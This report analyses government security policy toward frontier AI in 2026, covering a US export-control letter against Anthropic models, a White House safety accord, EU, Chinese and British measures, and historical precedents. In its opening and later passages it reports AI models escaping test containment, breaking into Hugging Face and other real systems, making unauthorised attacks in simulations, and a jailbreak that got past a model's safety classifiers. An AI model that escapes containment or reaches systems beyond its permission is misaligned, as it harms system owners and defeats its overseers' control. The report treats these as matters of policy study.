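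In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being tested broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the EU AI Act's research exemption covers such testing, and that the European Commission had begun asking OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models.

The wording supports arguments on both sides. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as trying a system out for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. A model that escapes from a simulation is acting in the real world, though nobody intended it to. The Act's preamble also states that models posing systemic risk, its term for those with high-impact capabilities, should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A preamble can guide a court's reading of a law but cannot override its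 articles.

Hugging Face was one of several cases. Martin reported in September that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means. AISI published a report on unsanctioned behaviour during a routine hacking test. It also found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on software that others depend on more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

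Testing is risky partly because testers want to know the worst a model can do, so they switch off its safeguards, give it tools and tell it to attack something. AISI did this with GPT-6.2 Astra in the days before OpenAI released it. Skipping such tests would be worse, since a developer would then release a model without knowing what it could do, but the tests require containment that works against the model being tested.

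The assumption that danger begins at release no longer holds. Release still increases the danger from misuse, because many more people can then use the model, so rules that apply at release are still useful. Even before the summer's incidents, lawmakers did not rely only on such rules. The AI Act requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the compute threshold, which can happen long before release. California's law requires large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Both duties depend on compute thresholds, so a capable model trained with little compute could be exempt from them while still in the laboratory.

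## How have governments changed their security policy for frontier AI so far?

Since the spring of 2026, governments have responded to new evidence about frontier AI within weeks or months, but few of their measures bind anyone for long. The United States went furthest. In June its Commerce Department issued an order under export law that took two of Anthropic's most capable models offline worldwide, then withdrew it 18 days later. The European Union has firmer legal powers but has used them more slowly. China has drafted controls on the AI technology its companies send abroad, and Britain relies on a state institute that tests models but does not license them.

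### The order of 2 June

Until spring 2026, declared American policy was to leave AI developers alone. That April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to 12 American technology and financial firms so they could fix flaws in their own software before attackers found them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the group grew by about 40 American software companies, and then by 111 organisations on a list that the administration approved.

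In early May, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let officials evaluate their new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, coordinates the evaluations. That month the Pentagon also signed agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

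President Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. On 2 June he privately signed a version that *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, describes as scaled back.

In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump gave agencies 30 days to strengthen their own defences and to set up a clearinghouse with industry for finding software flaws and distributing fixes. He gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government up to 30 days' access to such a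 model before offering it to other trusted partners. They could also help officials choose those partners.

The order therefore defines a dangerous model by what it can do, not by how much compute its developer used to train it. That avoids the main weakness of compute thresholds, though outsiders cannot check where a classified test draws the line. The order changed declared policy by treating new models as a national security matter, but participation was voluntary, so its effect on developers' practice depended on their consent. Section 3(c) rules out reading the scheme as authority for "mandatory governmental licensing". Trump provided no new money, so agencies had to work within their existing budgets and look for grant programmes with funds available.

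### Two models go offline

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day.

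Accounts of the next day differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours that Friday morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing only a "national security threat". At 5:21 p.m., nearly three hours after that deadline, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

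Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it would comply by disabling both models for everyone. They were offline by about 10 p.m. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their products also lost access. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), written for such companies, warned that foreign employees might be using a restricted model indirectly, through internal tools that called it automatically.

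### How one letter could do this

The Commerce Department usually controls exports by publishing rules, often after inviting public comment. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, can act faster by sending an "is-informed" letter. The letter privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports, effective immediately. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that BIS had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The letters normally concern particular customers, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

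The letter applied to people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule, which treats a company's release of controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as an export to that person's home country.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds for the controls, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

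Lawyers doubted both grounds, mainly because users of Fable 5 send text to a remote computer and get text back without ever receiving the model's weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS published opinions that remote access to cloud software is not an export. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

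Commerce could reply that access to Fable 5 amounts to handing over the technology, because a rival might "distil" the model by training its own on a huge number of Fable 5's answers. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because a determined engineer can also work back from a finished program to its source code, yet the regulations leave finished programs out of the deemed export rule.

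The regulation on military intelligence also fits the letter badly, because it concerns listed countries, while the letter covered citizens of every foreign country, including allies. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". He thought it might also breach the First Amendment, because courts have treated published code as speech, as in Bernstein's encryption case.

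Rozenshtein, a law professor, is more sympathetic to the government. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so a model's instructions for a cyberattack might themselves be an export. That theory would support blocking certain answers, or blocking foreigners altogether if Anthropic's filters did not work. But Lutnick required a licence for the models and did not mention particular answers.

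An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls a week later, which left the court little to decide.

### Why the government acted

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Sacks claimed that the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). The article's sources also said the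 government had told the company that this release would be the first test of the June order. But the process the order called for did not exist yet, and officials still had seven weeks to design it.

Anthropic denied refusing to fix anything and said it had "explicit approval" to release Fable 5, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). It later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon's researchers had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models it listed could write the exploit code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

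Anthropic had a lot of money at stake and ran these comparisons itself, but others can easily repeat them. If they are right, the letter could not have kept this ability from China, because China already had a model with it. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested both its original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, testers in Lutnick's own department thought better of Fable 5 than his letter implied.

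The jailbreak cannot explain the whole order. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards from the start, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards was little reason to restrict Mythos 5. Officials were also worried about who had access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to the 111 on the approved list, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off one such company when the government asked. The NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

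Politics probably played a part as well. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking ability. The NSA's concern looks genuine, but a rule based only on hacking ability would have covered those models too.

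### The easing and its conditions

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners without a licence. The permission also covered foreign employees of Anthropic and its partners, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list includes more than 100 American institutions. The model with fewer safeguards came back first, which suggests that officials cared most about who was using it.

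The same day, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would release its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI, which had received no letter like Anthropic's, called the restriction a short-term step. Reddie sees a wider change, from controlling things such as chips and model weights to controlling who may use a model and for what. Companies then have to do much of the policing, although their commercial interests may conflict with that role.

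Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and users got Fable 5 back the next day. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes his reason, a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, but Fox Business could not find out what had changed the evaluation. Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocked a larger number of harmless requests, including some routine coding, and passed them to an older model.

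According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic:

- to look for security risks and deal with them
- to work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models
- to report malicious activity

He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. He gave no criteria and offered no hearing or appeal. Anthropic separately promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. On 12 June, it had said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a law set out a fair and transparent process.

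The law firm Spencer Fane finds a striking tension between this episode and the June order's promise of no mandatory licensing. The order's wording permits both, because Section 3(c) limits only what that section authorises and a later clause preserves departments' powers under other laws. But developers had learned that the government could turn to compulsory measures if they did not cooperate voluntarily.

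Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination ...". S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied acting because of a phone call, but he also said that BIS had not needed the review by other departments that normally precedes a licence decision. Members of Congress had already written to Lutnick on 18 June about what they called a significant new use of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler was at the hearing to request $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million, though BIS enforces controls on many goods besides AI.

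### From "hoax" to the Accord

Over the summer, AI models carried out break-ins while they were being tested. Export controls do not address this problem, because the danger arose inside the companies. Trump was publicly dismissive at first. The Associated Press reported that on 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax".

Fifteen days later Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the contents as voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary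 safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and used the occasion to support building data centres quickly.

In early October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted its charter in the middle of that month, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The Accord had no dates until the task force met the six companies on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists what they agreed:

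| What each company agreed to | Due by the end of |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that watches over model safety | December 2026 |
| An outside auditor | December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Minimum standards for those controls | January 2027 |
| A meeting of independent board members to check compliance (an aim only) | January 2027 |

According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the Accord's controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". OpenAI's models did this when they broke into Hugging Face in July, so the Accord addresses a real failure. The controls will help prevent similar break-ins only if companies apply them to models still in testing.

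The pledges remain voluntary, as Stan points out, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company also hires its own auditor. If one of the six companies misses a deadline, the government cannot penalize it under the Accord, although Commerce could send another letter. In November, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

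### Europe, China and Britain

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, and the duties on developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission could now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 per cent limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, which includes all the leading American developers. Unlike Lutnick's letter, these powers rest on published duties, and the EU's Court of Justice can review the fines.

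The Commission has been slower to use its powers than the Commerce Department was in June. By mid-October it had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, though the Act's research exemption may hinder them.

China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October, including some that involve models, AI agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft would cover deploying a restricted model overseas, but not foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website, app or programming interface. The American order did almost the reverse, trying to control remote use of models that stayed in the United States.

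The Chinese draft also exempts technology that its makers have already published. This is sensible because nobody can recall a published model, but it means the draft doesn't cover many of China's best models. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The draft has already changed practice slightly, because exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect. On 3 November China's economic planning agency also promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, as the Chinese news site ifeng reported, but so far this is only declared policy.

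Britain began in 2023 by giving £100 million to a task force on advanced AI, which became the institute now called AISI that November. AISI helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before Anthropic released it, and its tests on simulated networks produced much of the public evidence on how well AI models can hack. But AISI is not a regulator, so it could not have stopped the release or ordered Anthropic to withdraw the model. Its influence depends on developers giving it access and on governments and companies reading its results.

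### How long after the evidence

For measures about hacking ability, the intervals below start in April 2026, when a model first took over AISI's small test network. For measures about the danger models pose before release, they start with the Hugging Face break-in in July.

| Measure | What changed | Time from notice |
|---|---|---|
| US early-access agreements, May | Practice, by consent | About 1 month |
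| US executive order, June | Declared policy | About 2 months |
| Commerce letter, June | Practice, for 18 days, then by promise | About 2 months |
| BIS budget request, July | Money, if Congress agrees | About 3 months |
| US Accord, September | Declared policy | About 2 months |
| Auditors and minimum controls | Practice, if companies comply | 5 to 6 months |
| EU enforcement powers, August | Law already in place | Under a month, on a schedule from 2024 |
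| EU investigations | Practice, if they open | At least 5 months |
| Chinese draft controls, October | Declared policy, plus registration | About 6 months |
| British institute, 2023 | Money and practice | 2 years 5 months before |

These intervals are short partly because they end at each government's first step. Several of the measures are drafts, requests or pledges, and the firmest American action lasted less than three weeks. The EU's powers took effect soon after the break-in only by chance, because legislators had set the date two years earlier with other dangers in mind. China's figure is the least certain, since competition with the United States may explain its draft controls better than anything a model did in April.

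## How far do the historical cases carry over to frontier AI?

The history of encryption controls is a good guide to AI models that developers publish, but a poor one to hosted models, which run only on a company's own computers. But the best published models are only months behind the best hosted ones, so a government that relies on controlling hosted models has to revise its policy much faster than navies, intelligence agencies and nuclear planners did.

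### The encryption argument

After the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two models in June 2026, several writers argued that Washington was repeating an old mistake. Foreign Policy in Focus' *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* makes the comparison most directly. It argues that the encryption controls failed because nobody can contain published mathematics, and that a trained model is also a file anyone can send abroad in seconds. It also cites the Wassenaar Arrangement's 2013 agreement to control "intrusion software", which was defined so vaguely that it covered tools for testing networks with the owner's permission. The Commerce Department withdrew its proposed rule after protests. ISACA's *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability* draws the same lesson from PGP.

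Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, do not mention encryption, but they also conclude that denying technology to rivals fails. They argue that three years of tightening chip controls did not stop China from narrowing the gap in AI. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. The day after the June order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. Graylin and Rosenwasser call this a response. The marketing may have been a response, but the model must have been trained before the order. OpenRouter's figures leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they probably overstate the Chinese share of the whole market.

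The encryption argument also gets some of its history wrong. Foreign Policy in Focus says that Clinton moved encryption export controls to the Commerce Department in 1996 because officials had seen that they could not contain the technology. But his order kept the controls in force even if foreigners could buy encryption elsewhere, and most of them lasted until 2000. If AI controls follow that pattern, they will stay in place for years after they stop working.

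### Why a hosted model is easier to control

Anyone with a home computer and a copy of PGP could use it, and nobody could take the copies back. According to Reddie, a hosted model gives people abroad access to an ability while the technology stays in the United States. That access can be withdrawn, and Anthropic took both of its models offline worldwide within five hours of receiving the Commerce Department's letter.

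A hosted model also depends on large numbers of advanced chips and specialised staff, which gives a government more to control. Controlling the staff is likely to backfire. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite a count by the research group MacroPolo in which more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States had trained abroad. Rozenshtein warns that a rule against foreign nationals could shut out the people who would fix a dangerous model. The June order also hurt defenders. Foreign Policy in Focus notes that Project Glasswing had already found more than 10,000 serious software flaws.

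Keeping a model's weights in the country does not stop people abroad from using its abilities. Just Security points out that a user in a restricted country could ask an American model for missile guidance code without obtaining its weights. The control therefore works only if the developer knows who its users are or can reliably block dangerous answers, and Anthropic could not check its users' nationality.

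### What open-weight models change

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses control of them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work if they apply at the right points. The obvious point to control is computing power, because a large model needs far more of it than PGP did. But journalists have reported the smuggling of about $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China, although Foreign Policy in Focus says that chips are heavy, come from a few makers and are impossible to smuggle in bulk. Chinese firms have also been able to rent chips from cloud companies. Running a model also takes much less computing power than training one. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took over AISI's hardest test network for $168. If an open-weight model reached that level, a shortage of chips would not stop a criminal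 group from using it.

Controlling a hosted model therefore buys time until an open one catches up:

time bought = gap between hosted and open models − time since the hosted model appeared.

If the gap is eight months and the government acts after one month, it gains at most seven. In the June case, it may have gained nothing if Anthropic's comparison with Kimi K2.7 was right.

China could change this calculation by telling its companies to stop publishing weights. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that in a July speech Xi Jinping called both for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) argues that China gives the weights away and sells the products around them, which gives Beijing a commercial reason to stay open. No single government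 could have cut off the supply of strong encryption in the 1990s, because programmers in many countries were writing it, but Beijing could cut off much of the supply of new open models. It could not recall the models already released.

The legal analogy is also uncertain. Judge Patel's ruling on source code may not extend to a model's weights, which nobody writes by hand or can read as a program. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights are speech, but still recommends First Amendment protections in any licensing system.

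### RAND's four comparisons

Encryption is only one possible precedent. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer 2024), a RAND report, compares encryption with nuclear technology, the internet and genetic engineering. The last column below is an addition to Vermeer's comparison and applies the same questions to AI today.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
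|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| High barriers to competing | Yes | Falling | No | No | High to train a model, much lower to run a published one |
| Physical things a government can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Chips, imperfectly |

Vermeer concludes that no precedent fits all of AI, and that the best one depends on how AI develops. If dangerous AI needs great resources and equipment that governments can monitor, something like the International Atomic Energy Agency might work. If AI poses little risk, governments could leave most of the rules to private bodies, as they did with the internet. If AI is dangerous but cheap to develop, Vermeer warns against copying the encryption controls and suggests learning from genetic engineering. In the 1970s biologists voluntarily paused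 some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people then met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 and agreed on rules for resuming them.

In 2026 an AI ability can start out expensive and well guarded, then become cheap within about a year once someone publishes a model that has it. A government would need strict controls on new models and a different policy for older ones. Asilomar is an encouraging precedent, but the biologists there broadly agreed about the risks and had far less money to lose from a pause than the six companies in the White House Accord. Vermeer notes that agreement broke down over editing human embryos, where commercial and ethical stakes were higher, and that many signatories of a 2023 call to pause AI development ignored it.

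### Lessons from the Cold War controls

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies limited technology sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom for today's export controls on China.

Export controls tend to grow because civilian and military technology overlap, presidents use controls to punish unrelated behaviour, and politicians gain by accusing officials of being soft. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on controlling exports of personal computers that anyone could buy in shops.

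Export controls also leak. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union milling machines that helped it build quieter submarine propellers. In the 1970s, CoCom's members requested thousands of exceptions a year. The Pentagon calculated that the American lead in microelectronics shrank from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later.

Finally, controls divide allies. When Washington tried to stop European firms from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline in the early 1980s, European governments told the firms to carry on.

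Lind and Mastanduno accept that CoCom's export controls probably delayed Soviet progress, but think the Soviet economy's inability to use new technology mattered more. China is much better at using what it obtains, and American allies depend on trade with it. Their argument is stronger for AI because the Soviet Union remained behind even after closing about six years of the gap in a decade, while a lead of only months could disappear through a much smaller leak.

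Their prediction that controls keep growing fits events since 2025 less well. They report that Trump restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and allowed them again by August, reportedly in return for Chinese concessions on minerals. Graylin and Rosenwasser add that Washington later approved limited exports of the better H200, and that Beijing discouraged its own laboratories from buying it. Controls can therefore shrink, but in the H20 case they shrank through a trade bargain, without anyone showing that the premise had failed.

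### Why AI leaves less time

A lag that was tolerable for a navy may be far too long for AI. If the hacking tasks that models can complete keep doubling in length every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, they grow during a lag by a factor of

2^(lag ÷ doubling time).

The US Navy took 31 months to change its doctrine after Taranto. Over the same period, the tasks AI models can complete would become about 97 times as long, or about 15 times as long even at AISI's earlier estimate of eight months per doubling. Lind and Mastanduno quote the analyst Gregory Allen's complaint that the government had managed only "one update per year" to its chip rules. The June letter came much faster, but before the government's own test of dangerous models was ready.

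Private companies also hold most of the evidence about frontier AI. Officials learned of the Fable 5 jailbreak only because Amazon told them. In the historical cases, the US Navy owned its carriers and ran its own exercises, and the Pentagon did its own studies of a first strike.

### Applying the predictors

Realistic trials were the best sign of timely revision in the earlier cases, and here AI has an advantage, because AISI can run a simulated break-in many times for a few hundred dollars each. But there is no agreement to act on the results, which currently bind officials no more than the fleet exercises bound American admirals. According to Hoefer's *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026), no published standard links a finding from the government's tests to a restriction. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reports that in mid-October the administration had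 still not released its framework for reviewing models.

AISI has funds for testing but no power to give orders. BIS has that power, but its budget request rests partly on having more controls to enforce, which gives it a reason to keep them. Rivalry between agencies has not helped much so far. The Pentagon penalised Anthropic for keeping too many limits on its models, and three months later Commerce restricted the company for having too few.

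Companies with money at stake will push for looser rules, as they did with encryption in the 1990s. Their lost sales are now weaker evidence that a rule is wrong, because an AI model can help its user attack someone else, while encryption mainly protected the people who bought it. The companies are also divided, since Anthropic has asked for some tighter rules. A control on one company's model also helps its competitors, as OpenAI found for a couple of weeks in June.

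Institutions revise doctrine fastest when a replacement is ready. Network defenders have faster patching and new cryptographic standards. New career paths will come too late to matter, and rules about danger before release will probably change more slowly than rules about defending networks, because nobody has an equally well-tested way to contain a model that tries to escape its test environment.

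### What to expect, and what would prove it wrong

These predictors support five expectations for the period to the end of 2027:

| Condition | Expectation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI keeps making attacks faster | Agencies that defend networks, such as CISA and the NSA, adapt first | Federal agencies routinely miss CISA's three-day deadline |
| Legislators do not revisit compute thresholds | The thresholds stay in law while officials judge models by testing them | Regulators bring their main cases under the thresholds, or lawmakers replace them |
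| Commerce does not have to compare a model with those already available | Controls on hosted models outlast the scarcity they protect | Commerce lifts a control within three months of an open model matching the restricted one |
| Washington keeps trading chip controls for concessions | The controls follow trade talks | Officials publish evidence about a chip's effects and change the rule to match |
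| AI companies choose their own auditors | Safety rules inside laboratories change mostly on paper | An auditor's finding stops a training run or a test |

The expectation about network defenders is the safest, because CISA has already shortened its deadline, its officials can see the attacks, and no powerful group profits from slow patching. CISA can change a deadline in a day, but thousands of organisations then have to install the patches. Private companies, which CISA's deadlines do not bind, will probably take longer.

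Compute thresholds are likely to stay in the legal text even if they stop guiding practice, because keeping them takes little effort and legislators would have to act to remove them, though the European Commission can adjust its own. The June order's statement that it authorises no mandatory licensing may also stay in the text while practice departs from it. Conner already describes the American arrangements as a de facto licensing system.

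The expectation about hosted models depends on a choice Hoefer describes. Officials can ask whether a model adds to what an adversary could already do, or only whether it has a dangerous ability. The first test resembles the duty to consider foreign suppliers, which Clinton removed for encryption. Hoefer doubts that agencies know enough about models worldwide to apply it, and so expects them to favor the simpler test. The simpler test has a serious argument in its favor, since a government that waits for proof that an ability is new may act too late to contain it. That test also lets officials keep a control in place after the ability has become common.

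One case already counts against this expectation. Lutnick withdrew the June controls after 18 days, although nothing obliged him to compare Fable 5 with its rivals. But Anthropic's commitments and a customer's lawsuit also gave him reasons to withdraw them, so it is hard to tell whether the evidence persuaded him.
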